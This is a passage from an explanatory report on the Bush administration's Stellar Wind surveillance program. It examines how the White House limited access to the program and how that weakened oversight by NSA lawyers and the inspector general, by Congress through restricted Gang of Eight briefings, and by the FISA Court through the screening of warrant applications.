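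### Who controlled the access list

Getting onto the list was much easier for people who ran the program than for people who might question it. Hayden could approve access for NSA, CIA and FBI staff who worked on it, and he later passed this power to the program's manager. But he needed White House permission to brief members of Congress, FISA Court judges, the companies' outside lawyers and the NSA's own inspector general. Gonzales said that Bush personally decided every request to give access to someone outside operations, including Justice Department officials, because he wanted to keep the program a "close hold".

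The list still grew quickly. More than 190 people had access within 30 days, and more than 500 by June 2002. The NSA Office of the Inspector General broke down the program's total clearances by institution:

| Institution | People cleared |
|---|---|
| NSA | 1,936 |
| FBI | 467 |
| CIA | 460 |
| Justice Department, excluding the FBI | 64 |
| Congress | 60 |
| FISA Court | 14 |
| White House | 14 |
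| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 13 |
| Defense Department, excluding the NSA | 5 |
| **Total** | **3,033** |

The NSA, the FBI and the CIA account for about 94 percent of the total. The Justice Department's figure of 64 also makes its early role look larger than it was. Until Yoo left in May 2003, only three of its officials outside the FBI had access: Yoo, Ashcroft and James Baker, who ran the office that handled FISA applications. Almost all of the 64 gained access after the department had certified the program many times.

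Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general until August 2003, never got access, although Ashcroft asked the White House to add him. Gonzales recalled Ashcroft complaining that it was "inconvenient" not to have Thompson or his own chief of staff on the list, but said he never got the impression that this affected the quality of the department's advice. Ashcroft declined to be interviewed, so the inspectors general could not find out how hard he had pressed for more help.

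The department's terrorism prosecutors had no access to Stellar Wind until mid-2004. Prosecutors sometimes have to give defendants evidence that the government holds, so someone had to work out what to do about information from the program. That job went first to Yoo, although the prosecutors knew this area of law best.

There is no record that Robert McNamara, the CIA's general counsel in October 2001, learned of the program before he retired that November. Rizzo gained access in December 2001 but could not see the Justice Department's opinions. He got to read them only in July 2004, in Addington's office, by going through Addington, whom he knew.

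### The NSA's lawyers ask to see the opinion

The NSA's lawyers knew about the program and advised on it every day, but the White House would not let them read the legal opinion that supported it. When Deitz asked to see it, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line.

On December 8, 2003, the NSA tried again to see the opinion. Its inspector general and deputy general counsel asked for it at a meeting with a Justice Department official about metadata and an upcoming audit of the program. Addington, whom they had not expected at the meeting, refused and said that any request had to come from Hayden himself. Hayden told the NSA Office of the Inspector General that he never asked for or read the opinion.

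The deputy general counsel understood that the opinion was confidential legal advice to the president. This is a recognized reason to withhold legal advice, but it has little to do with protecting intelligence sources. The NSA's lawyers already knew how the program worked and whom it targeted, so the opinion could have told them little new about its operations. It would have shown them how Yoo had described the NSA's activities, and they were well placed to notice any errors.

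Deitz, his deputy and the inspector general all said they could do their jobs without the opinion, because they could judge the program's legality themselves. But the inspector general found it "odd" that the NSA would carry out a program everyone knew raised legal questions without learning the legal theory behind it. As of March 2009, none of the three had seen the opinion's full text. The NSA did get to comment on the opinion that replaced it in May 2004.

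### Internal controls and the missing inspector general

On October 8, 2001, Hayden told the people chosen to run the program that they would do exactly what the order said and "not one electron or photon more". He did not show them the order, which he kept in his office safe. At first, only he, three lawyers, the program managers and a few operational staff could read it.

The head of the NSA's counterterrorism unit was not allowed to read it either, even though he approved the American targets. If he had a question about what the order permitted, he had to ask the lawyers. When the White House changed the order, the lawyers summarized the changes by email or explained them at meetings.

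The agency's inspector general found that limited access to the order was a primary cause of two early violations of it. In March 2003, on his recommendation, Hayden began sending the program manager and two managers in the counterterrorism unit letters that explained the rules. Until then, the people applying the rules had worked for about 17 months without a written explanation of this kind.

For the first ten months, most of the oversight inside the NSA came from one of Deitz's deputies, the associate general counsel for operations. He reviewed proposed targets and took problems to the Justice Department. This helped check that the staff were following the president's order, but it could not test whether the order itself was lawful, and his office had already told Hayden that it was.

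The NSA's inspector general gained access only in August 2002. The available explanations for the delay do not fit together well:

- Deitz said that the president would not allow anyone to brief the inspector general before then.
- Hayden did not remember the reason. He thought it would have been inappropriate to include the inspector general while nobody knew how long the program would last and before operations had settled down.
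- The inspector general's report suggested that Bush may have wanted to wait until the agency had a permanent inspector general instead of an acting one. emptywheel, a blog on national security, pointed out that the permanent inspector general, Joel Brenner, started in April 2002, four months before he gained access.

The report said the exact reasons could not be determined. Hayden's explanation is plausible for the first few weeks, when NSA staff believed the program was temporary. It is less convincing for the following summer, because Bush had renewed the order at least five times by then. A new and unsettled program also needs more checking than an established one, and several of the known violations happened early.

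Deitz's account is the best supported because Hayden partly confirmed it, recalling that he had to "make a case" to the White House before the inspector general could be added to the access list. Whatever the reason for the delay, the White House controlled the decision.

Once the inspector general had access, his office carried out three investigations and ten reviews over the life of the program, according to the inspectors general. It recommended tighter controls and found no intentional misuse. It issued its first report in February 2003, sixteen months after collection began.

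### Reports to the Intelligence Oversight Board

Concerns should also have been able to reach people outside the NSA through the Intelligence Oversight Board, but the agency had to report to the board only activities it had reason to believe were unlawful. Since the NSA's lawyers had concluded that Stellar Wind was legal, they could take the view that they had to report only individual violations of the president's order, not the program itself.

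These violations went to the president instead. In March 2003, the inspector general recommended that Hayden report them to Bush, and the inspector general's office had prepared 14 such notifications by October 2006. The NSA began including violations in its quarterly reports to the board only in January 2007, when the program was ending.

In July 2009, the NSA (2009) told the board that it had no reason to believe its activities that quarter were unlawful, "except as previously reported to you or the President". This wording allowed the agency to leave out matters it had already reported to the president. If the reports from 2003 to 2006 contained the same exception, the agency could have omitted the violations of the Stellar Wind order without making a false statement. The board's members would have had no way of knowing whether the exception covered anything.

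The board existed to give the president advice from people outside the agencies. It would have sent him serious cases anyway, but reporting straight to him bypassed that advice, and Bush had ordered the program himself and was renewing it every few weeks.

### Whether security explains the list

Limiting access reduced the risk of a leak, and the NSA checked each quarter whether the people on the list still needed access.

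But security does not explain which people the White House kept off the list. By June 2002, more than 500 people knew about the program. Bybee and Thompson would have added less than half a percent to that number, and both were senior officials in the department responsible for the program's legality. The refusal to show the opinion to the NSA's lawyers is even harder to justify on security grounds, since they already had access to the program.

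The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer for the first legal assessment. He found that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was "at a minimum" factually flawed, and that the White House's strict controls on access had undermined the department's ability to give the president the best available advice. The public version of the inspectors general's review called the limits on Justice Department access "overly restrictive".

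The best evidence for this conclusion is that when the access list changed, Philbin found serious problems in the opinions. The White House itself had selected him to replace Yoo, so it had no reason to expect a hostile review. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, agreed with Philbin soon after gaining access that November. The flaws were fairly easy for an experienced lawyer to see, but they lasted almost two years because no lawyer in the office besides Yoo could read the opinions.

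Even then, the White House resisted adding more lawyers. Philbin had to push for Goldsmith's access, and Addington told him to justify the request before it could go to the president. In December 2003, Goldsmith asked to add the new deputy attorney general, James Comey. Addington and Gonzales "bristle[d]", according to Goldsmith's notes. They repeatedly asked why he needed more people, and agreed only in late January.

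It is less clear why the White House kept the list so short. It may have wanted to prevent objections, or believed that adding even a few more lawyers was an unnecessary risk. Addington, the person best placed to explain, either declined an interview request or did not respond to it. The inspectors general also held Ashcroft partly responsible, since he should have recognized that one lawyer was not enough and done something about it. He had kept certifying the program while his deputy did not know it existed.

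## What Congress was told

The White House also decided which members of Congress could know about Stellar Wind. Hayden wanted to tell some of them. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, he told Cheney that he had no concerns about the program's legality but worried about the politics, and after some hesitation the White House let him brief a few members. emptywheel's *Warrantless Wiretap Memos Timeline* records that Bush explicitly limited briefings to Congress on October 5, 2001, the day after he signed the first order. Bush also noted that he intended to inform appropriate members once he judged that national defense allowed it.

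### Who attended the briefings

Hayden and White House officials gave the first briefing on October 25, 2001, to the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. By January 2007, Hayden and his successor at the NSA, Keith Alexander, had given about 49 briefings to members and their staff. Only 17 of these came before *The New York Times* exposed part of the program in December 2005, according to the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI. After the disclosure, the rate rose from about one briefing every three months to about one every 12 days.

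The administration declassified its own list of briefings in May 2006. It showed 30 briefings by then, half of them since the disclosure, and 31 members who had attended at least one (USA Today, *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs*, 2006). The two counts of briefings before the disclosure differ slightly, but both show that most members whom the government told about the program were told only after newspapers had reported it.

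| Date | Members at the briefing |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2001 | Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi (House intelligence committee), Bob Graham and Richard Shelby (Senate intelligence committee) |
| December 2001 | Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, senior members of the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee |
| July 17, 2003 | Pat Roberts and Jay Rockefeller (Senate intelligence committee) and their House counterparts |
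| March 10, 2004 | The Gang of Eight |
| March 11, 2004 | Tom DeLay, the House majority leader |
| May 17, 2006 | The full intelligence committees, for the first time |

Before the disclosure, Inouye, Stevens and DeLay were the only members briefed who had never belonged to the Gang of Eight, according to emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008). According to the blog, Inouye and Stevens were presumably told because their subcommittee had to approve money for the program. This is plausible, since the NSA paid for Stellar Wind out of supplemental counterterrorism funds. If so, the White House made an exception for two members whose budget votes it needed, while most of the members responsible for overseeing intelligence knew nothing about the program.

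The phrase "Gang of Eight" also overstates how many members of Congress were usually briefed. Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, pointed out that the administration had generally briefed only the heads of the intelligence committees. The party leaders joined them on March 10, 2004, when the White House needed support in a dispute with the Justice Department.

### What the members heard

The public still knows little about what the briefers said. Hayden told the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI that he did more than "flip through slides" and that the briefings lasted as long as members had questions. In May 2006, the week after USA Today revealed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, reporters asked members whether the briefings had covered it. None of those interviewed would answer, saying the briefings were classified.

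Evan Bayh, a Democrat on the Senate committee, had just attended his first briefing. "One of the problems is you never know what you don't know," he said. He thought the administration had given the committee quite a lot of information but could not say how complete it was.

A member who heard only about intercepting terrorists' calls would have known about a program with a few thousand targets in the United States, while one who also heard about the metadata would have known that the NSA was storing the calling records of a large share of the country. To find out which description they had received, members needed to check it with someone else, and the White House's conditions made that very difficult.

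### What the conditions prevented

Members could not discuss the program with their staff or with colleagues outside the briefings, even those on the same intelligence committee. Some congressional staff probably got access eventually, since the 49 briefings included staff. But in July 2003 Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate committee, could not consult his staff or a lawyer on his own.

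Without a lawyer, a member had little chance of judging whether the program was legal. To test the administration's claim that the president could bypass FISA, a member had to know about FISA's exclusivity provision, its 15-day exception for declared wars and the *Youngstown* case. A committee lawyer could have found all three in public sources without seeing the secret legal opinion.

Technical claims were just as hard to check. Suppose a briefer said that the NSA searched its phone records only for the contacts of suspected terrorists. That would be broadly accurate, but a member might not realize that a search of two hops, which includes the contacts of those contacts, can reach thousands of people with no known link to terrorism. An engineer on the committee's staff would probably have asked how many hops the analysts followed and how many records the NSA kept.

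The ban on talking to colleagues mattered even more for legislation. A member who wanted to restrict the program or cut its funding needed a majority, but could not tell other members what they would be voting on. The Senate was able to act against another program, Total Information Awareness, because it was public and senators had heard of it. *TIA and TSP Timing* (emptywheel, 2007) notes that on July 18, 2003, the day after Rockefeller's briefing, the Senate voted unanimously to block funding for this Pentagon project to search large collections of data for signs of terrorism.

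Hearings were not practical either, because a committee cannot question a witness about a program that most of its members are not allowed to know exists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Closemouthed on Eavesdropping*, senior intelligence officials first testified to Congress about the NSA program in February 2006, more than four years after it began.

The committees' rules gave every member access to all papers and other material that the committee received. But if the briefers left no papers, members who weren't briefed had nothing to ask for. A briefed member who relied on memory would also have struggled to notice whether the description of the program had changed since the last briefing, at a time when the president was changing the orders.

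A briefing could even leave a member with less freedom to act, because a senator who had attended one had to avoid the subject of government surveillance in public, while unbriefed senators could still speculate about it. Republicans saw this as an advantage in 2006, when the White House finally agreed to brief the full committees. "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet," a senior Republican aide told the Los Angeles Times, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006).

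### Pelosi's question and Rockefeller's letter

Pelosi wrote to Hayden on October 11, 2001, a week after Bush signed the first order, with concerns about the NSA's electronic surveillance and the legal authority for it. She was first briefed on Stellar Wind two weeks later, although emptywheel's timeline describes her letter as expressing concerns about the program.

She was apparently responding to an earlier briefing about steps Hayden had taken on his own authority after the attacks. He replied that in that briefing he had been trying to emphasize his use of "my authorities to adjust NSA's collection and reporting." The digital rights group EFF quotes this reply from *Bush's Law* by the journalist Eric Lichtblau, who took it to mean there had been no presidential directive.

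Hayden's answer may have been literally accurate, since he had approved new collection himself on September 14. But it left out Bush's order, which Pelosi did not know about and which mattered much more to her question about legal authority. The public could not read her letter until January 2006, when the government declassified it at her request, according to *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, from Speaker Pelosi's office.

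Rockefeller's letter is better evidence of a member's doubts about Stellar Wind, because he wrote it after a briefing on the program. He became the committee's ranking Democrat in January 2003, according to UPI (2005), but was first briefed only on July 17, according to Talking Points Memo, a political news site. He wrote to Cheney by hand that day.

Rockefeller's letter raised "profound oversight issues". He wrote that he was neither a technician nor an attorney, and that the security restrictions and his inability to consult staff or counsel left him "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The media watchdog Media Matters (2006) published part of the text, and Shrader's Associated Press report, *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*, quoted the conclusion.

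The briefing also reminded Rockefeller of Total Information Awareness and made him more worried about where the administration was heading on security, technology and surveillance. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the Senate committee's secure offices as a record. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney replied, according to a passage from his book *State of War* quoted by EFF.

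Although Rockefeller could send a letter to one of the program's main sponsors, he could not discuss his concerns with most of the people who might have helped him act on them. He released the letter on December 19, 2005, three days after *The New York Times* published its story about the program.

### The dispute over the law

In January 2006, Alfred Cumming, an intelligence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research agency, concluded in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* that if Stellar Wind was an intelligence collection program, limiting notice to the Gang of Eight "would appear to be inconsistent with the law" (Cumming 2006). Congress had made explicit in 1991 that only covert action qualified for such limited notice, and Cumming thought the public descriptions of the program fit intelligence collection better than covert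 action.

The duty to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of other intelligence activities took its wording from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a joint committee of Congress oversight of nuclear energy. When Congress adopted the phrase for intelligence in 1980, the Senate committee said it meant complete and timely notice, in as much detail as the committees required. It also expected officials to volunteer information instead of waiting for members to ask. Reports on significant planned activities had to be in writing.

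One of the administration's two main arguments for telling fewer people relied on the "due regard" phrase. It was that discussing the program more widely might expose sensitive sources and methods. Congress had accepted part of this reasoning. The 1980 Senate report recognized that officials might, in "extremely rare circumstances", withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a collection program from the committees. But as Cumming pointed out, it did not recognize a right to hide the program's existence. The statute's wording is less precise, so the administration could argue that the report should not narrow it. Even so, telling most of the committees' members nothing for more than four years left the duty to inform them with little effect.

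The other argument was precedent. The committees' leaders had sometimes accepted notice limited to the Gang of Eight or to the four committee heads. Officials also normally informed each committee's chair and ranking member first, often in writing, but the other members could usually see that material afterwards and get follow-up briefings if necessary. With Stellar Wind, officials told the leaders to keep the information from their own committees. Cumming found no law that barred the leaders from sharing it, so the ban seems to have been a condition set by the executive branch.

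Calling the program a covert action would not have solved the problem. According to Cumming, a president who limits notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight must still fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion". The lawmakers who negotiated the 1991 rule took this to mean within a few days, although President George H. W. Bush reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. Specter said the administration had broken the National Security Act because it had usually not told even all eight leaders.

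Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chair of the House intelligence committee, complained to the head of the Congressional Research Service on February 1, 2006 that its work on these matters had not been free of "partisan or other bias". The Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, said some readers would consider the service's findings "tentative or even timid". Cumming did set out the administration's possible arguments and qualify his conclusion, but his reading is still more convincing than the administration's because it explains why Congress wrote a separate rule for covert action.

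The limited notice also worried Deputy Attorney General Comey, who gained access to the program in 2004. He was particularly concerned that Yoo's legal analysis involved ignoring an act of Congress without fully notifying Congress.

### Whether the briefed members consented

Leaders of both parties knew about the program, and some attended many briefings. By May 2006, Jane Harman, who had succeeded Pelosi as the top Democrat on the House committee, had been to eight, Hoekstra to seven and Pelosi to five. The NSA also answered questions about the program from Inouye, Stevens, Pelosi and Rockefeller. Hayden said that no member at any of the briefings suggested the NSA should stop.

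In January 2006, Bush said the members had been able to express their approval or disapproval. Pelosi and Rockefeller denied this. Hoekstra and Roberts, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, said they could not recall certain members objecting. After Rockefeller released his letter, Roberts accused him of "feigning helplessness" and said that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch, as The Washington Times (2005) reported.

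Hayden's claim and Rockefeller's letter can both be true, because Rockefeller could have serious doubts about the program without demanding that it end. He told Cheney that he could not evaluate what he had heard, and a member in that position had good reason to hesitate before asking the NSA to stop something that officials said was preventing terrorist attacks. The lack of such a demand is therefore weak evidence that the members would have approved the program after getting proper advice. Their views at the time are also disputed. Gonzales said there was a "consensus" at the March 2004 meeting that the program should continue, but Pelosi, Rockefeller and the former Senate minority leader Tom Daschle denied this.

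Roberts was right that the members had some power. The committee heads from both parties all knew about the program, and the White House would have found it awkward to refuse if they had jointly asked it to clear even one committee lawyer. But most of the tools that could have forced a change required other members' votes. For example, both chambers had a procedure for an intelligence committee to disclose classified information in the public interest, but the committee had to decide to use it, and most of its members did not know there was anything to disclose.

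Roberts used one of those tools in 2006, after Bush nominated Hayden to lead the CIA. He insisted that every member of his committee get a briefing before the confirmation hearing, and Bush agreed, according to the committee's press release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House*. The program was public by then, so Roberts could openly explain his demand. His explanation closely resembled the complaint he had dismissed five months earlier: "There was no way we could fulfill our collective constitutional responsibilities without that knowledge."

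## What the FISA Court was told

The White House let Hayden brief a few members of Congress within weeks, but it apparently had no plan to tell the FISA Court, since the program ran without the court's orders. The court found out because the FBI investigated the program's leads, and some of those investigations led to requests for ordinary FISA warrants.

Suppose the FBI agent in Ohio from the earlier example wants a FISA order to tap the local phone. The application must show probable cause, and the best evidence may be the call from Pakistan that the NSA found. The judge needs to know where that evidence came from to decide how reliable it is and whether the government obtained it lawfully. But the lawyer writing the application does not know the source, and lawyers familiar with the program are not allowed to tell a judge who has not been read into it.

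The FBI might also ask to tap a phone that the NSA was already intercepting under the program, a situation officials called "dual coverage". The judge would then be authorizing surveillance without knowing it was already under way.

### How James Baker found the program

James Baker ran the Justice Department office that wrote FISA applications and presented them to the court. The fullest account of his role, the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009), relies heavily on his own recollections.

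A few weeks after September 11, an FBI colleague approached Baker outside the department and said, "There is something spooky going on." The colleague said that someone seemed to be collecting calls between foreign countries and the United States without FISA orders, and that some people at the FBI were getting nervous. Baker knew nothing about it.

Several weeks later, Baker was reviewing a FISA application when he noticed that a passage about connections between phone numbers did not give its source in the usual way. The lawyer handling the application told him that the FBI would say only that the information came from a "special collection". Baker refused to file the application.

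Baker then went to Daniel Levin, who worked for both Ashcroft and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller. Levin needed White House permission to explain the program and pressed for it until Addington agreed. Levin briefed Baker in December 2001, and the NSA formally read Baker in the following month. Baker was responsible for the government's dealings with the court, but he got access only because he had noticed signs of the program himself.

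Levin also gave him Yoo's November opinion. Baker thought it was legally flawed and was surprised that it did not mention *Youngstown*, an omission Philbin also noticed in 2003. But Baker said he lacked the legal staff to challenge it. He thought a working group could have found a way to bring the program under FISA, but with only three people in the department read in, he had no power to set one up. So at least one Justice Department lawyer saw a major defect in the opinion about a year and a half before the department began to reconsider it.

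### The application Baker would not sign

Baker told Levin that the court had to know about the program. Levin first suggested that Ashcroft order Baker to keep quiet while officials considered the question, and Baker drafted the order himself. Ashcroft signed it on January 17, 2002. The order acknowledged that applications would contain Stellar Wind information and directed Baker to file them without telling the court that the program existed.

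Levin and Ashcroft soon agreed with Baker, but Gonzales and Addington would not brief any judges. On a weekend in January, the FBI sought emergency approval to monitor someone's phone. The application contained the same kind of unexplained language, and it was the first FISA application for that person's calls, so Baker realized that the NSA had already been monitoring a domestic number without a court order.

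Baker consulted the department's legal ethics office. Its chief told him that a lawyer must tell a judge all the material facts, and that this duty is stronger when the judge hears only one side. Baker told Levin that he would not sign the application or let anyone in his office sign it.

Addington still refused to brief the court, so Levin signed the application himself and took it to the home of Judge Claude Hilton. Levin said he told Hilton that the application involved a "special classified program", and that Hilton approved it without asking questions. Hilton could have demanded more information, so secrecy alone does not explain why the court failed to check the application that weekend.

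Levin recalled Addington saying afterwards that Baker should be fired for insubordination, but Baker kept his job. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI had only Levin's account of the remark because Addington did not give them an interview. Ashcroft, the FBI and the White House expected many more applications based on the program's leads. They accepted that they could not handle them all this way and agreed to brief one judge.

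### One judge at a time

On January 31, 2002, Royce Lamberth, the court's presiding judge, came to Ashcroft's office. Hayden explained how the program worked, Yoo explained the legal argument, and Baker proposed a way to handle the affected applications. Levin recalled that Ashcroft emphasized they were not asking the court to approve the program. According to Baker, Lamberth replied that it all depended on getting "five votes on the Supreme Court", but that he was comfortable with it.

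The Washington Post's account in February 2006 was less reassuring. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The FISA Court and the NSA Surveillance Program*, unnamed sources said that Lamberth and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had both warned officials that the program might be declared unconstitutional if someone challenged it in court. Both judges also believed they had no authority to rule on the president's power to order it. The two accounts are compatible, since Lamberth's remark about five votes suggests he thought the Supreme Court could go either way.

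Kollar-Kotelly received her first briefing on May 17, 2002, two days before she formally replaced Lamberth. She asked how far the president's power to order warrantless surveillance extended, and that same day Yoo wrote her a letter that largely repeated his November opinion. She read it at the White House with Addington, Gonzales and Yoo, and could not keep a copy or take notes. She later wrote that the letter gave a broad overview of the legal authority but did not analyze the program's specifics. In August she read Bush's first order.

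She therefore saw more of the legal reasoning than the NSA's lawyers did. But without a copy or notes, she could not easily check Yoo's argument against the statutes and cases, which was the best way to find what he had left out.

The other FISA Court judges had no access to the program, even though they already handled secret terrorism cases. Kollar-Kotelly repeatedly asked the government to brief them, but Ashcroft told Baker that the White House would not allow it. In January 2005 she wrote that the executive branch was still refusing because of the need for strict secrecy.

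### How the screening worked

Baker's office screened every international terrorism application for links to Stellar Wind before filing it, a process the staff called "scrubbing". Lawyers copied out any information that came from the NSA, and a legal assistant sent it to the agency, which wrote "yes" or "no" beside each passage to show whether it came from the program. About once a week, the office also sent the NSA a list of the phone numbers and email addresses it wanted to target, and the agency marked the ones it was already intercepting under Stellar Wind.

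| From | Rule on program information | Who heard the affected cases |
|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | It could stay in the application if the government identified it to the judge orally | Lamberth only |
| May 2002 | The government had to remove it and tell the judge if this weakened the case | Kollar-Kotelly, at first alone |
| March 2004 | The FBI also had to check whether any number or address had appeared in a program report | Kollar-Kotelly, and from November 2004 other judges after she had cleared the application |
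| January 2006 | Much the same | Any judge, since all had now been briefed |

Kollar-Kotelly accepted that the FBI and the NSA would sometimes target the same phone. But she apparently told Baker's office to stop using a phrase that had flagged such cases for Lamberth, because she did not want to appear to approve the NSA's interception.

Baker could not tell his staff what the screening was for. His deputy, Peggy Skelly-Nolen, recalled him saying that he needed to tell her something he couldn't tell her. She ran the screening for about two years before she gained access to the program in March 2004. Some lawyers were so uncomfortable with the unexplained changes that she had to reassign their cases.

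Ashcroft was also the only official who could approve the affected applications. His deputy, Thompson, could normally do so, but he was not read in. In January 2002 David Kris, a lawyer who handled national security matters for Thompson, told Baker not to send him any applications containing Stellar Wind information. Kris knew the program's name but not what it did.

Skelly-Nolen therefore carried stacks of applications to Ashcroft's and Kollar-Kotelly's homes, often on weekends. When Ashcroft was abroad, she faxed him only the signature page, usually with a note from her or Baker saying the application was proper. He relied on the judgment of a lawyer who did not know about the program either.

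If Kollar-Kotelly was out of town, Baker either had the application flown to her or asked the NSA to stop intercepting the phone. If the NSA stopped, the Attorney General authorized emergency FISA surveillance to avoid a gap, and another judge could then hear the application because the program no longer covered that phone. This happened a couple of times a year. It complied with the rule, but the other judge did not know that the NSA had just been listening.

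### What the screening missed

For the first two years, the screening looked for information that an application attributed to the NSA. But the FBI disguised Stellar Wind leads before sending them to its field offices, so an application could include a phone number from the program without mentioning the NSA.

Kollar-Kotelly asked about this in 2002. Baker told her the leads were like "salt in soup" and impossible to take out once mixed in, so she did not require a check. He was wrong, since the FBI and the NSA could trace at least some of the leads. The FBI's lawyers might have corrected him, but they said he never told them about the screening, and they learned of it only in 2004.

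Baker also discovered that the NSA was not giving him a complete, up-to-date list of the people it had monitored, according to the Post report quoted in emptywheel's *What happened to that third branch oversight* (2013). The department therefore could not tell whether it was seeking warrants for people the NSA had already spied on. Baker warned Kollar-Kotelly in 2004, and she complained to Ashcroft. This was apparently one of two times in four years that Baker warned the presiding judge that the government might have improperly used program information to get warrants, according to the same story, quoted in Eschaton's *Illegal* (2006).

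The Post linked the judge's complaint to a temporary suspension of the program. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that a similar link in The New York Times was wrong, because the suspension came from a dispute between the Justice Department and the White House. The judge's objections alone probably did not stop any part of the program.

Her objections did matter in March 2004, when she learned that Bush had renewed the program without the Justice Department's certification. She planned to insist that FISA applications exclude all Stellar Wind information, including any that had reached them indirectly. An internal Office of Legal Counsel memorandum warned that this "would have virtually crippled all counter-terrorism FISAs".

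Justice Department and White House lawyers met with her on March 18 and promised new legal opinions that would ease her concerns. She then told Baker in a handwritten note that she would not sign an application if a Stellar Wind lead was the sole or main reason for starting the investigation, even if the agents had later found their own evidence. She also asked for written assurances, because the earlier ones had all been oral. The Office of Legal Counsel sent her a draft opinion in which it argued that no law restricted the indirect use of the program's leads.

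They settled on a compromise. The FBI would check every phone number and email address in an application against the program's reports, and one that matched could stay for either of two reasons:

- **The FBI had an independent source.** In one case, the FBI had obtained a phone number through a national security letter before the NSA reported it.
- **The FBI would inevitably have found it.** In another case, a business's number first appeared in a Stellar Wind report, but the department argued that agents would have found it anyway, perhaps from phone records, physical surveillance or the suspect's trash.

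The judge could verify an independent source by comparing dates. Inevitable discovery was much harder to test because it depended on a prediction of what agents would have done, and no opposing lawyer was there to challenge it.

Kollar-Kotelly sometimes asked for more support or crossed out paragraphs and noted that she had not considered them. In one or two cases, she ordered the removal of program information that the government arguably needed to show probable cause, but she still approved the applications. The inspector general found no case in which the screening had prevented the government from getting FISA surveillance. One likely reason is that, according to an FBI lawyer, the FBI already knew about nearly all the matching numbers.

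### Evidence that prosecutors did not know existed

The program created a similar problem in criminal trials. Prosecutors must give defendants certain evidence, including any that is favorable to them and material to their guilt or punishment, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). If the NSA had recorded a defendant refusing to join a terrorist plot, the recording could have helped the defense, but a prosecutor who had never heard of Stellar Wind would not have known that such a recording might exist. Screening did not solve this problem, because it only kept program information from being used against defendants.

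Baker raised the issue in 2002 because of a particular case. FISA surveillance had also captured the material that the program intercepted, so the government could produce it without mentioning the program. The department made no plan for future cases. When the question came up again, Yoo advised Ashcroft not to disclose the program's intercepts. The inspector general found that Yoo had misunderstood the facts of the case. Yoo told a separate internal inquiry that criminal law was not his area.

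In July 2004 Patrick Rowan, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, and his supervisor, Christopher Wray, gained access to Stellar Wind. Wray said they were "kind of left on our own". Rowan wrote a memorandum on the unresolved issues, but the Office of Legal Counsel did not follow up on his request for more research.

Meanwhile, the department relied on what Rowan called an "informal process". The NSA knew roughly which terrorism cases were under way, and prosecutors sometimes asked it to search its files. If it found evidence that could help a defendant, it was supposed to tell officials who were read in. Rowan was confident that they would drop the case or find another way to avoid disclosing the program. But the NSA had to recognize helpful evidence, often without knowing what the defense would argue.

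After the program became public in December 2005, defense lawyers asked for anything it had collected on their clients. The department responded under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a 1980 law that lets a judge review secret evidence without the defense present. It argued that it had not used the material as evidence and that any connection to the evidence it did use was too remote to matter. The law also lets prosecutors give the defense a summary or admit the relevant facts, but in every filing the inspector general reviewed, the department asked to withhold the material entirely. The prosecutors trying the cases almost never took part, because they still had not been read into the program.

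These filings put the question before a judge, but only when a defense lawyer had asked about the program. Defendants whose cases ended before the program was disclosed did not know to ask. In 2009, the inspector general urged the department to consider whether it had to re-examine past cases.

### Robertson's resignation and the full briefing

James Robertson resigned from the FISA Court on December 19, 2005, three days after *The New York Times* exposed the program. His letter to Chief Justice John Roberts gave no reason, according to JURIST's *FISC judge resigns in protest over NSA domestic surveillance* (2005). Holland (2005) wrote in the Associated Press article *Judge resigns from secret court apparently over domestic spying* that Robertson declined to comment, but that the Post reported he thought the program was legally questionable and might have tainted the court's work.

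That concern was reasonable. Since November 2004, judges who did not know about Stellar Wind had been approving screened applications. Kollar-Kotelly had assured them that they could properly decide each case on the information in front of them, but they could not check this themselves.

On January 9, 2006, the court's judges received a classified briefing at the Justice Department. Kollar-Kotelly had requested it, according to *Spying program bypassed classified briefing for judges* (Sherman, 2006). The White House had turned down her requests for years, but this briefing came less than a month after the program became public.

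### Oversight or protection for the warrants

Briefing Judges Lamberth and Kollar-Kotelly mainly protected the FISA warrants. Baker wanted the court to know about the program because he feared losing the court's trust if the judges later discovered information from it in warrant applications. The rules that followed covered only those applications. Kollar-Kotelly said her aim was to protect the FISA process "without opining" on the program's legality.

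Protecting the warrants was important because, if a court later ruled the program unlawful, defendants could challenge evidence from FISA surveillance that had relied on it. Baker described a similar danger in testimony about a proposal to let the government get FISA orders with less evidence. He warned that if courts found the lower standard unconstitutional, it could "put at risk ongoing investigations and prosecutions". The Federation of American Scientists' *When Is Intelligence Considered “Collected”?* pointed out that the NSA program was already using a lower standard at the time.

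Kollar-Kotelly also had more power than Rockefeller, because the government regularly needed her signature. She could reject an application, strike out evidence, demand written assurances and decide which cases she would hear herself. But she could not order the NSA to stop or tell another judge about the program, and she could not rule on it until the government asked the court to approve it. Her strongest threat was to refuse applications connected to the program's leads. Carrying it out would have blocked court-supervised surveillance of suspected terrorists while leaving the warrantless program running.

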